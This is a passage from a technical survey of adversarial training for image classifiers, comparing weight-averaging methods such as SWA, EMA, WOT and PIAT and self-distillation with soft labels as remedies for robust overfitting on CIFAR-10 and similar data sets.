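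The median also needs more storage than a mean, because an exact median requires all the snapshots, while a mean can be updated from one extra copy of the weights. A WRN-34-10 has about 46 million weights, or roughly 185 megabytes at four bytes each, so 60 snapshots (one per epoch) would take about 11 gigabytes. They can stay on disk, and computing a median takes little time compared with an epoch of PGD-10 training. Hu and colleagues call the extra computation negligible, which is therefore plausible, though they publish no timings.

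### Letting held-out images choose the coefficients

The methods so far fix in advance how much each snapshot counts. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) introduces Weighted Optimization Trajectories (WOT), which instead learns the coefficients from images outside the training set.

WOT starts halfway through a 200-epoch run and works in cycles of 1,600 steps, about four epochs at a batch size of 128. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights at the start of a cycle. Training proceeds normally, and every 400 steps WOT records how far the weights have moved, which gives four changes $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_4$. It then searches for the coefficients that give the lowest robust loss on 1,000 held-out images:

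$$\min_{0\le a_i\le 1}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_{\theta_0+\sum_i a_i\Delta_i}(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The search uses gradient descent and starts with all coefficients at zero. The running model's weights then become $\theta_0+\sum_i a_i\Delta_i$, and the next cycle starts from these weights.

Setting all coefficients to 1 would leave the running model unchanged, and setting them all to 0 would undo the whole cycle. The values 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 would give the equal-weight average of the cycle's four snapshots. WOT can reproduce an average of the cycle if that does best on the held-out images, or reject a harmful stretch of training. The simpler version, WOT-W, learns one coefficient for each change. WOT-B learns a separate one for each block of layers within each change, which makes 24 per cycle for a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18 with its layers in a different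 order.

On CIFAR-10 with that network, WOT-B scored 48.96% against AutoAttack and WOT-W 48.36%, compared with 47.94% for an EMA. SWA also did better than the EMA in the same experiments, so the EMA was not the strongest baseline. The table gives the AutoAttack accuracies.

| Method | PreActResNet-18, best | PreActResNet-18, last | WRN-34-10, best | WRN-34-10, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 48.02% | 42.48% | 51.77% | 46.78% |
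| SWA | 48.93% | 48.61% | 53.38% | 52.25% |
| WOT-W | 48.04% | 48.36% | 52.84% | 52.88% |
| WOT-B | 48.90% | 48.96% | 52.23% | 53.89% |

The last checkpoint sometimes beats the "best" one because PGD-10 on validation images, and not AutoAttack, chose the best.

On the smaller network, WOT-B and an early-stopped SWA perform about the same, at 48.96% and 48.93%, and WOT-W is behind both. The paper reports a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points for WOT's results over three runs. On the WRN-34-10, WOT-B scores 0.51 points above the best SWA checkpoint, a gain that may be real but is not large. WOT's clearer advantage is that it needs no early stopping.

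This may be because the mean of the learned coefficients fell to a very small value after about epoch 150 on the PreActResNet-18 and epoch 100 on the WRN-34-10. From then on, WOT undid most of each cycle's training. This is close to gradual early stopping, and WOT uses a validation set of the same size as Rice and colleagues did.

The held-out images are essential. When WOT-B chose its coefficients with 1,000 training images instead, accuracy fell to 41.02%, below even the last checkpoint of ordinary training. Learning only a few coefficients also matters. Using the held-out images to train all the network's weights gave 45.26% accuracy, probably because 1,000 images are far too few for that many weights.

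WOT's largest reported gain is on SVHN, where WOT-B scored 51.83%, early stopping 45.72% and SWA 40.24%. The SWA average started after the first learning-rate drop. Rice and colleagues had found that robust accuracy on SVHN begins to decline before that drop, so the average may have consisted almost entirely of overfitted snapshots. SWA might have scored much higher with an earlier start.

WOT adds little to training time or memory use. A hundred epochs on the PreActResNet-18 took 135 minutes instead of 129, and memory use rose from 4,213 to 4,635 megabytes.

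### Restarting each epoch from the average

WOT changes the path of training because it writes its result back into the running model. Hwang and colleagues did the same with an average in 2020. PIAT, the method introduced in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), does so from the first epoch. It is meant to reduce both the large swings in robust accuracy early in training and the later decline.

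If $\theta_t$ denotes the weights at the end of epoch $t$, PIAT computes

$$\theta'_t=\lambda_t\,\theta'_{t-1}+(1-\lambda_t)\,\theta_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{t+1}{t+10}$$

and starts the next epoch from $\theta'_t$. The formula looks like an EMA, but the feedback changes what it does. Epoch $t$ started from $\theta'_{t-1}$, so its final weights are $\theta'_{t-1}+\Delta_t$, where $\Delta_t$ is the epoch's total change. Substituting this gives

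$$\theta'_t=\theta'_{t-1}+\frac{9}{t+10}\,\Delta_t$$

PIAT trains normally for an epoch and then keeps only part of the change in the weights. It keeps 82% after the first epoch, 13% after epoch 60 and 7% after epoch 120. Late training therefore changes the model very little, whereas in an ordinary EMA run the model being trained can move far into an overfitted region while the average trails behind.

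Liu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the reduced overfitting. It uses a first-order expansion to show that predictions change less between epochs when $\lambda_t$ is close to 1. This happens because the weights move less, and it would be equally true of a network that stopped improving too soon. Their experiments with fixed $\lambda$ are more informative. A small value worked better early in training, while a large one prevented overfitting later, which supports raising $\lambda$ gradually.

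The main results come from combining PIAT with a new loss that aligns the relative sizes of the logits for clean and perturbed images. With a ResNet-18, accuracy against AutoAttack was 48.80% at the best checkpoint and 47.97% at the last, compared with 46.33% and 41.36% for ordinary training.

Without the new loss, PIAT raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a WRN-32-10 against PGD-20 from 48.77% to 52.80%, but accuracy against AutoAttack rose only from 47.78% to 48.35%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.31 points. The AutoAttack gain of 0.57 points is small enough that another pair of runs might not reproduce it. PIAT's gains against AutoAttack were much larger with the TRADES loss (3.35 points) and on CIFAR-100 with the ordinary loss (5.48 points).

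Liu and colleagues do not report variation between runs, though their gains of three to five points are far larger than the variation other groups report. More seriously, they do not compare PIAT with a plain EMA or SWA. A plain EMA requires the same extra copy of the weights and might give the same gain. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether feeding the average back into training improved anything.

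### Baselines that differ by six points

Reported AutoAttack accuracies for ordinary adversarial training of a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 differ by about six points, though they should be roughly the same in different laboratories. The best checkpoint in the WOT experiments scored 51.77%, and *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 51.67%, but Hu and colleagues report only 45.62%. MEAT's gain of 9.58 points over ordinary training would shrink to about 3.5 against either of the other two baselines.

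The plain averages agree much better, at 52.79% in Hu and colleagues' experiments and 53.38% for SWA in the WOT experiments. The median's 55.20% is still higher than both. But Hu and colleagues also lowered the learning rate gradually, and the experiments with SEAT show that a smoother schedule can add several points.

The WOT comparison is also weak on tuning, because it includes one EMA result and no search over decay rates. When Gowal and colleagues varied the decay rate on CIFAR-10, the best value gave a robust accuracy 1.85 points higher than the worst, a larger gap than WOT-B's 1.02-point lead over the EMA. One experiment did tune SWA's settings, using the held-out images. The tuned version scored 48.22%, slightly below the 48.61% of the standard settings, perhaps because it had 1,000 fewer training images.

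### Sudden collapse in single-step training

Jia, Zhang and colleagues mainly studied single-step training, which replaces the ten small steps of PGD-10 with one large step. In their experiments, this cut the training time of a ResNet-18 from 4.4 hours to 0.9. Single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks.

A single step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss changes almost linearly within the perturbation limit. Suppose the loss along the attack direction rises until 4/255 and then falls. A step of 8/255 overshoots the peak and produces an image that is easy to classify. The network then trains on these easy images, while PGD, which takes smaller steps, can still find the peak.

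Jia, Zhang and colleagues observed this by tracking how often the training attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, its success rate dropped sharply at about epoch 20, just as robust accuracy against PGD-10 collapsed. Starting each attack from a random perturbation delayed the collapse until about epoch 70, and training with two-step PGD prevented it.

Averaging the weights at a fixed decay rate of 0.999 did not prevent the collapse. The table gives accuracy against AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained for 110 epochs with random starts.

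| Average | Robust, best | Robust, last | Clean, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.07% | 0.0% | 83.82% |
| EMA, fixed decay rate | 45.15% | 0.0% | 84.90% |
| EMA, variable decay rate | 46.63% | 46.57% | 79.50% |

The robust weights' share of the fixed EMA becomes negligible long before training ends. At a batch size of 128, ten epochs are about 3,900 steps, so ten epochs after the collapse the earlier weights have a combined share of $0.999^{3900}$, or about 2%. After forty epochs, their share is less than one in a million. A longer window would increase their share, but mixing robust and collapsed weights does not guarantee a robust network.

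The variable decay rate responds to the quality of the attack. For each batch, Jia, Zhang and colleagues divide the accuracy on perturbed images by the accuracy on clean ones. Call this ratio $\Lambda$. A high value means that the attack rarely succeeds, which is a warning that the network may be collapsing. With $\nu$ as the threshold, the decay rate becomes

$$\tilde\tau=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } \Lambda<\nu\\[2pt] \dfrac{\Lambda}{\nu}\,\tau & \text{if } \Lambda\ge\nu\end{cases}$$

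A higher decay rate gives the new weights less influence, but the formula as written allows rates above 1. With a threshold of 0.8 and a ratio of 0.9, for example, a base rate of 0.999 would become about 1.12. The new weights would then have a negative coefficient, and repeated updates would push the average further away from them. The code presumably limits the rate to 1. In that case the rule would nearly amount to turning averaging on or off, because a ratio just 0.1% above the threshold would reach the limit and freeze the average.

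A frozen average would also explain why the best and last checkpoints are almost equally robust. The rule resembles automatic early stopping, but it does not require attacking a validation set with PGD. It does not repair the running model, because the average never feeds back into it. The gain over the fixed EMA's best checkpoint is only 1.48 points, and Jia, Zhang and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between runs.

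They prevent the collapse itself by improving the attack. For each training image, they store gradient information from earlier epochs and use it to choose a better starting perturbation. With this change alone, the network reached 44.92% accuracy against AutoAttack, and adding the variable EMA raised this to 46.08%. A further loss term, which keeps the network's outputs similar before and after the attack step, raised accuracy to 49.02% without averaging and 49.51% with it. Once training no longer collapses, averaging adds about 0.5 to 1.2 points, and most of the improvement comes from the better attack and the extra loss term.

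The complete method took 1.2 hours, about a quarter of the time of PGD training. The PGD network did not use averaging, so it is fairer to compare it with the single-step version without averaging. The PGD network scored 48.93% and the single-step version 49.02%, so they were about equally robust.

Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, compared more than ten single-step methods and concluded that plain averaging does not improve the basic version with random starts. They attribute this to weights learned from weak adversarial examples, and their own method automatically selects the more robust weights to average. They combine it with Cutout and a penalty that makes the network's outputs change less abruptly. Their conclusion about plain averaging seems to conflict with the fixed EMA's rise from 37.07% to 45.15% in the table,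 but that gain exists only at the best checkpoint, before the collapse, and the final weights show no benefit.

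## Distillation from a fixed earlier model

Distillation from a fixed earlier model changes the training labels, unlike weight averaging, which only changes which weights are kept. It takes two training runs. The first is an ordinary adversarial run that produces the teacher. In the second, the teacher's weights stay fixed while a student with the same architecture starts from new random weights and learns from both the teacher's soft labels and the hard labels.

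### The procedure and its cost

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, write the student's loss on a perturbed image as

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_T\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $\theta_0$ for the teacher's. The mixing weight $\lambda$ sets how much the soft labels count, and $\mathrm{KL}_T$ is the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions at temperature $T$. The attack targets the student, so the teacher has to label images that someone else's attack produced:

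```
θ₀ ← one checkpoint of an ordinary adversarial run
θ ← new random weights
for each batch (x, y):
    δ ← PGD-10 attack on the student θ
    p ← soft labels of the teacher θ₀ for x + δ, at temperature T
    θ ← SGD update of θ on (x + δ), with targets y and p
evaluate θ and discard θ₀
```

Running the teacher adds one forward pass to a training step that already takes about eleven forward-backward passes, which is roughly 3% more computation. Training the teacher adds far more. If its run is as long as the student's, total computation doubles. If the teacher only needs to reach its peak robustness, shortly after the midpoint of a 200-epoch run, the total is about one and a half times that of ordinary adversarial training. Weight averaging adds almost no computation, so distillation has to bring a larger gain to be worth using.

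### Two teachers and an average

Chen and colleagues gave the student two teachers. One comes from adversarial training and the other from ordinary training on unperturbed images. With $p_r$ and $p_s$ for the soft labels of the robust and the standard teacher, the loss has three terms:

$$w_h\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)+w_r\,\mathrm{KL}_T\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),p_r\big)+w_s\,\mathrm{KL}_T\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),p_s\big)$$

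The weights $w_h$, $w_r$ and $w_s$ balance the hard label and the two teachers. Chen and colleagues use the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy as the robust teacher and the one with the best clean accuracy as the standard teacher. They also average the student's weights with SWA, starting at the first learning-rate drop.

Chen and colleagues report gains of 3.72 to 6.68 points in clean accuracy and 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy. Their experiments cover five data sets and three kinds of adversarial training (PGD, TRADES and single-step). To rule out the possibility that tiny gradients were hiding weaknesses, they also tested with transfer attacks, which use perturbations computed on a different network.

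The gains come from three changes combined, and it matters which of them produce the gains because SWA needs no teacher. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs with parts of this combination. They used a temperature of 2 and a mixing weight of 0.5 for the robust teacher, as Chen and colleagues had suggested, and a weight of 0.2 for the standard teacher. They measured robust accuracy against AutoAttack.

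| Training | Robust, best | Robust, last | Clean, at best robust checkpoint | Clean, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels only | 47.35% | 41.42% | 82.67% | 84.91% |
| Robust teacher | 48.76% | 46.33% | 82.89% | 85.49% |
| Both teachers and SWA | 49.98% | 49.89% | 85.06% | 85.52% |

The robust teacher raises robust accuracy by 1.41 points at the best checkpoint and 4.91 at the last, but the student still loses 2.43 points after its peak. Adding the standard teacher and SWA removes nearly all of that decline but hardly changes the final clean accuracy, which the robust teacher alone had already brought to 85.49%. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint rises by more than two points, probably because that checkpoint comes later in training.

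These runs do not separate the effect of the standard teacher from that of SWA. The WOT experiments tested SWA alone on the same architecture in another laboratory, where it raised the best checkpoint by 0.91 points and the last by 6.13. This suggests that SWA prevents the late decline at least as well as a robust teacher with these settings, while the teacher raises the peak somewhat more. Laboratories differ too much for a firm ranking, but SWA could account for most of the combined method's stability at the end of training.

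### When the label no longer fits the image

Dong and colleagues also suggest why soft labels help. Adversarial training gives a perturbed image the label of the original. If the perturbation makes a cat look slightly more like a dog, the correct label for the new image is less certain, but the hard label still assigns "cat" a probability of 1. They argue that this mismatch acts as label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training set, and that robust overfitting results from the network fitting those labels.

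A small shift can produce a lot of noise because it affects every image. Suppose that the true label distribution of each perturbed image puts 90% on the original class and spreads 10% over the others. If someone labelled many such images by drawing from that distribution, a tenth of the labels would differ from the ones used in training. In general, let $p_e$ be the share of wrong labels among $N$ training images. With probability at least $1-\gamma$,

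$$p_e\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|P_{\text{assigned}}-P_{\text{true}}\big\|_{TV}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\gamma}}$$

The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and it equals 0.1 in the example. The square-root term accounts for random variation and is only 0.006 with 50,000 images and $\gamma = 0.05$.

To show that attacks cause such a mismatch, Dong and colleagues first consider an attack on an ideal classifier that predicts the true label distributions. The main term of their lower bound on the noise is proportional to $\epsilon(1-q)$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit and $q$ is the average probability of the assigned label before the attack. The bound therefore grows with the perturbation limit, at least while the limit is small, and with the share of ambiguous images. This fits the observations that robust overfitting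 disappears when the limit is small or when the training set contains only clear images.

The step from the ideal classifier to a real one is weaker. A person may not notice a perturbation of 8/255, so if "true" means what people would answer, the perturbation barely changes the true distribution. Dong and colleagues argue that an adversarially trained network approximates the true distribution, so an attack that changes the network's prediction must also change the true distribution. Their bound on the approximation error depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the training images. If every image needs its own ball, the bound for ten classes is above 1.8, but the error is a total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1. Larger balls reduce this term of the bound but increase another, so the theorem is unlikely to guarantee much for a data set like CIFAR-10.

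Their experiments are more convincing. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a WRN-28-5 on them without any further attack. At a large perturbation limit such as 16/255, the network clearly overfitted. It did not overfit on the original images, or on images with random noise of up to 80/255. So neither perturbed inputs alone nor an attack that keeps adapting to the network explains the overfitting. The remaining explanation is that the perturbations push images towards other classes while the labels stay the same. However, the effect was clearest at twice the usual perturbation limit.

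Dong and colleagues found another sign of label noise by training for much longer. In ordinary training with many wrong labels, test error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. With a constant learning rate, the robust test error of their WRN-28-5 also began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network only overfitted, and a small one kept improving, as happens in ordinary training with noisy labels. These results support the label-noise explanation, but few people would train five times as long to reverse the overfitting.

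### Setting the temperature and the mixing weight

If hard labels are wrong for perturbed images, the best soft label is the one closest to the true distribution. Dong and colleagues use the blend

$$\lambda\, f_{\theta_0}(x+\delta;\,T)+(1-\lambda)\,y$$

as the target, where $y$ is the hard label written as a vector. The temperature corrects the teacher's confidence on images that it classifies correctly. The hard label helps on images that it gets wrong, where the teacher ranks the correct class too low.

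The true label distribution of a perturbed image is unknown, but the average cross-entropy with the correct labels over a whole validation set is lowest when the predictions match that distribution. Dong and colleagues therefore choose the $T$ and $\lambda$ that minimise this loss. Because the blend already contains the correct label, the minimum would be $\lambda = 0$, with no teacher. To avoid this, they replace the hard label during the search with the prediction of an overfitted network, usually the last checkpoint of an ordinary adversarial run. Such a network nearly reproduces the hard labels on training images, and its predictions on validation images show how well that confidence generalises. The search takes little computation, but it needs the last checkpoint, so the teacher's run can no longer stop at its peak.

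The overfitted network is an imperfect substitute for the hard labels because it is confidently wrong on many attacked validation images, whereas the hard labels are correct for the original images. This may bias the search towards giving hard labels too little weight, but the results suggest that any such bias does little harm. All figures are for AutoAttack, and each cell lists the result for the best checkpoint, then the last.

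| Setting | Hard labels | $T=2$, $\lambda=0.5$ | Tuned $T$ and $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 47.35 / 41.42% | 48.76 / 46.33% | 49.05 / 48.80% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 52.29 / 46.04% | 53.11 / 50.97% | 54.17 / 53.71% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.50 / 45.53% | 48.74 / 47.52% | 48.75 / 48.39% |
| CIFAR-10, single-step | 41.96 / 35.39% | 42.82 / 41.61% | 44.11 / 43.75% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 24.79 / 19.75% | 25.77 / 23.58% | 26.36 / 26.24% |
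| TinyImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 17.20 / 15.40% | 17.86 / 17.18% | 18.29 / 18.39% |

Tuning almost eliminates robust overfitting without any averaging. At the best checkpoint, it improves on the fixed settings by only 0.01 to 1.29 points. Dong and colleagues do not report the variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be chance. TRADES gains least, perhaps because its second term already trains the network towards its own soft predictions. Clean accuracy also improves. On CIFAR-10, the tuned PreActResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 84.26% at the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy and 84.47% at the end of training, so one checkpoint was close to the best on both measures. The improvement in robustness does not seem to come from gradient masking, since accuracy against the gradient-free Square Attack rose from 53.47% to 55.23%.

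The tuned temperatures in these experiments range from 1.12 to 2.18, but the mixing weight always falls between 0.78 and 0.85, so the consistent change from the earlier settings is that the hard label gets less weight. This barely changes the target for an image that the teacher classifies correctly. If a cat image has logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, the earlier settings give cat a target of 0.84, and the tuned ones ($T = 1.47$, $\lambda = 0.8$) give it 0.82. If the teacher mistakes the cat for a dog, and the cat and dog logits swap, the earlier settings still give cat 0.63, but the tuned settings give cat 0.36 and dog 0.62. A mixing weight of 0.5 always leaves the correct class at least half of the probability, so the student is still trained to fit it. With a weight of 0.8, the student need not fit images that the teacher could not learn either.

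### Combining tuned labels with different averages

Dong and colleagues also combined the tuned labels with the standard teacher and SWA, then replaced SWA with an EMA with a decay rate of 0.999, which Rebuffi and colleagues had used. Each cell again gives the best and last robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Averaging | Both teachers, $T=2$, $\lambda=0.5$ | Both teachers, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SWA from epoch 80 | 49.98 / 49.89% | 50.03 / 50.05% |
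| EMA from epoch 80 | 49.00 / 48.04% | 49.35 / 49.25% |
| EMA from the start | 49.01 / 48.01% | 49.32 / 49.25% |

With the EMA, the student trained on the earlier settings lost about one point after its peak, while the tuned student lost 0.1 points or less. Dong and colleagues conclude that the original combination depends on well-chosen SWA settings. They are right, but the one-point decline is small compared with the six-point decline when training with hard labels.

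A plausible cause is the length of the average. The starting epoch cannot be the cause, because the EMA gave the same result whether it began at epoch 80 or at the start of training. At a batch size of 128, the EMA's window is about 2.6 epochs, so by epoch 160 it no longer includes the robust weights from around epoch 80, which SWA still includes. The tuned student depends less on those earlier weights because its later ones are nearly as robust, but it still finished 0.80 points lower with the EMA than with SWA.

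On CIFAR-10 with SWA, tuning adds only 0.05 points to the best checkpoint, so good averaging and good labels largely substitute for each other. On SVHN, tuning adds 2.70 points. The original combination peaked at 47.88%, barely above the 47.83% from hard labels, and finished at 46.46%, while the tuned version peaked at 50.58% and finished at 50.09%. As in the WOT experiments, SWA may have started too late on SVHN, but better labels can still help because they affect the student from the first step.

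### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues explain the benefit of soft labels without assuming that hard labels are wrong. Some features belong to one class and others to several, such as wheels, which both cars and trucks have. Shared features help robust classification because they rule out many classes at once, as wheels rule out frogs. But they also raise the logit of every class that shares them.

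Hard labels penalise a network for using features that classes share. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a class's logit is the predicted probability minus the target. If the network gives a car image a 10% probability of being a truck, a hard label's target of zero for truck pushes that logit down. A soft label that also gives truck 10% produces no gradient on the logit. According to Wei and colleagues, shared features reduce the overall loss early in training, when it is high. Later, the network can lower its training loss further only by relying on features specific to one class, so it stops using the shared ones and loses robust accuracy on new images.

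Wei and colleagues measure how much classes share features in the network's last layer. The logit for a class is a weighted sum of features. Averaging each feature's product with its weight over the attacked test images of a class gives a vector of what the network relies on for that class. The cosine similarity between two such vectors measures how much the classes have in common, and the overall score is the sum of the positive similarities over all pairs of classes. In a 200-epoch run with a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the score rose from epoch 70 to the robust peak at epoch 108 and was much lower by the end. With distillation, the best and last checkpoints had similar scores. Wei and colleagues found the same contrast between the best and overfitted checkpoints of hard-label training with other data sets, architectures and types of perturbation limit.

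The comparison with distillation is weaker evidence than it looks. A distilled network hardly overfits, so its last checkpoint resembles its best one in most respects. Any method that prevents overfitting might therefore leave the score unchanged. An experiment that suppressed shared features directly, without changing the labels, would be a better test of cause and effect.

The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that the probabilities of similar classes matter. Label smoothing is a rough test of this, because it gives every wrong class the same probability and so contains no information about similarity. Stutz and colleagues found that it raised final robust accuracy by only 1.6 points, while Dong and colleagues found that a robust teacher raised it by 4.91 points even before tuning. The networks and settings differ, but labels that show which classes are similar seem to help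 more than labels that are only less confident.

### The best checkpoint helps and the last one hurts

All of this assumes that the teacher's soft labels are good. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, tested how much the choice of checkpoint matters by training one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with hard labels and taking two teachers from that run. One was the checkpoint with the best robust test accuracy, typically reached between epochs 100 and 120, and the other was the last checkpoint. They then distilled each teacher into a new ResNet-18. The student of the best checkpoint overfitted much less than a network trained on hard labels, whereas using the last checkpoint made the late decline in robust accuracy worse.

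Architecture, data and teacher training are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the teacher changed after its peak. Using the test set to choose the best checkpoint leaks a little information, but hardly enough to explain opposite outcomes.

The likely reason is that an overfitted teacher has fitted most of its training images even under attack. Its soft labels for those images are close to hard labels, so they contain little information about similar classes or difficult images. A network at its peak robustness is still uncertain about many training images, and the student learns from soft labels that reflect this uncertainty. Dong and colleagues also used the last checkpoint, but only as a substitute for hard labels.

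### Images the student cannot learn

Lee and Chung trace the problem to a group of training images. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and attacked the CIFAR-10 training set with PGD-10 at each network's robust peak. They call an image unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassify it. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for the ResNet-18, 1,697 for the WRN-28-10 and 1,559 for the WRN-34-10. About a tenth of the training set is unlearnable for a ResNet-18, but larger networks learn most of those images.

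Lee and Chung shuffled only the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. By the end of training, the network fitted nearly all the shuffled labels under attack, and its robust test accuracy followed almost the same curve as with correct labels. Shuffling the same number of labels among learnable images severely reduced robust test accuracy. The correct labels of the unlearnable images thus contribute almost nothing to robust test accuracy. The network appears to memorise them one by one, and for a network of this size they behave like label noise even though they are correct.

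In another experiment, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting grew with the share of unlearnable images when the model was trained on hard labels. When a suitable teacher was used instead, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%. The student's robust accuracy on the training images also stayed below 100%, which is consistent with the student not fitting the unlearnable ones.

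In the two-class case, let $s$ be the student's probability for the correct class and $a$ the teacher's. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's logit for the correct class is $s-a$. On an image that the student cannot learn, $s$ stays near 1/2. An uncertain teacher also has $a = 1/2$, so the gradient is zero and the image does not change the student. A confident teacher has $a \approx 1$, so the gradient stays at about −1/2 until the student fits the image, which it does by memorising the noise in that particular image because it has no robust feature to use.

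Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a two-layer network that cannot represent one of two robust features. With a confident teacher, the student learns the other feature but also memorises noise, and its robust test error approaches a value of at least 1/2. With an uncertain teacher, the error approaches zero, even when training runs long enough for a student with a confident teacher to memorise noise. Because the proof imposes the limitation on the student, it shows that the mechanism can work but not how much of the overfitting in real networks it explains.

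The analysis also fits self-distillation less exactly than distillation from a larger teacher. The theorem assumes that a confident teacher uses a real feature that the student lacks. A teacher with the student's own architecture has no such feature, and the last checkpoint is confident because it has memorised the images. The gradient argument still applies, since it depends only on the teacher's confidence, but it predicts that a confident teacher is about as bad as hard labels and does not explain why the last checkpoint would be worse. It does give a good reason to use the best checkpoint of the same architecture, because that network is uncertain about the images its student will be unable to learn.

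Memorisation makes the network less robust on images that it still classifies correctly. In the ResNet-18 runs with hard labels, 10.21% of the test images were robust at the peak but not at the end, while only 3.30% became robust over the same period. Without perturbation, the final network correctly classified more than 95% of the images that lost robustness. Its accuracy on them fell to nearly zero as the perturbation grew to 8/255, so overfitting seems to move the decision boundary closer to these images while leaving most of them on the correct side.

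### Why a more robust teacher can be worse

The role of confidence is easier to see with larger teachers because public models vary widely. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, trained ResNet-18 students from four of these models with the same distillation method. They measured robust accuracy against AutoAttack and its decline after the peak against PGD-20.

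| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's decline after its peak | Transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points | 98.1% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points | 67.7% |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points | 14.9% |
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points | 19.9% |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. The WRN-28-10 did worst despite being the smallest teacher here, which counts against the common explanation that such failures come from a difference in size. Its student scored close to the 40.85% of a ResNet-18 trained on hard labels, as the theory predicts for an overconfident teacher.

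The two bad teachers give nearly all the probability to the correct class, even on images perturbed to fool the student. Lee and Chung connect this to what they call adversarial variance, a measure of how much a student's predictions under attack change when it trains on a different sample of the data. Students of confident teachers had higher variance and greater robust overfitting. Differences among four teachers could have many explanations, so Lee and Chung also took one good teacher, the WRN-70-16, and mixed increasing shares of the hard label into its outputs. Variance rose steadily with the hard label's share, as did overfitting. Dong and colleagues similarly found that a student overfits less when hard labels have a weight of about 0.2 instead of 0.5.

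Lee and Chung attribute the problem to student attacks that do not transfer to the teacher. They call a training image transferable if the student's perturbation moves the teacher's prediction at least as close to its prediction under an attack computed against the teacher as to its prediction for the clean image. When an attack does not transfer, the teacher's prediction stays close to its confident prediction for the clean image. Lee and Chung therefore multiply each image's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's prediction, which is zero for a completely confident prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely, so that confident labels count for little. With the WRN-94-16 as teacher, the student's robust accuracy was 50.34%, compared with 44.94% for the best of six existing distillation methods. With the WRN-28-10, it rose from 44.76% to 50.35%. With a good teacher,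 the gain was only 0.14 percentage points, since there was little to correct.

In their 2026 paper, Lee and Chung use entropy to choose the teacher. They attack a student-sized network trained with hard labels, collect the training images it misclassifies when its robust accuracy peaks, and compute each candidate teacher's average entropy on those images. Across 19 public models, teachers with higher entropy tended to have more robust students, while teachers with higher robust accuracy tended to have less robust ones. Lee and Chung then compared two teachers using five distillation methods. Students of the teacher with an entropy of 0.059 averaged 40.68% accuracy against AutoAttack and lost 7.23 points after their peak. Students of the teacher with an entropy of 1.882, out of a possible 2.303 for ten classes, averaged 50.59% and lost 0.53 points.

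High entropy alone does not make a good teacher, because a network that assigns every class equal probability has the highest possible entropy. The criterion makes sense only for choosing among teachers that are already robust. The high-entropy teacher was also trained on soft labels, so its labels may be better in ways that entropy does not measure.

The two papers differ somewhat on which labels are harmful. Transferability puts more than 80% of the images in the problem group for the two bad teachers, while the unlearnable images make up only about a tenth of the training set for a ResNet-18. Weighting by entropy reduces the influence of every confident label, including those of easy images, which the later theory treats as harmless. Reducing the weight of only the unlearnable images would show whether the broader correction is necessary.

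For a ResNet-18-sized network, a well-chosen larger teacher still works better than an earlier copy of the network. The best students of such teachers reached 52% to 53% accuracy against AutoAttack, while the tuned self-distillation of Dong and colleagues reached 49.05% without averaging and 50.05% with SWA and the standard teacher. Part of that difference may come from the distillation method, since simpler methods with a good larger teacher scored between 48% and 50%. Using a larger teacher also requires having one, and for the largest networks there may be none.

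## Distillation from a teacher updated during training

A fixed teacher has to complete most of a training run before its student can start, and someone has to choose the right checkpoint. A network can avoid both steps by using a running average of its own earlier weights as the teacher. Computing soft labels from this average adds a forward pass or two to each training step, but doesn't require a second run. Unlike a fixed teacher, however, the average changes with the student, so it can get worse if the student overfits.

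### Averaging weights or averaging predictions

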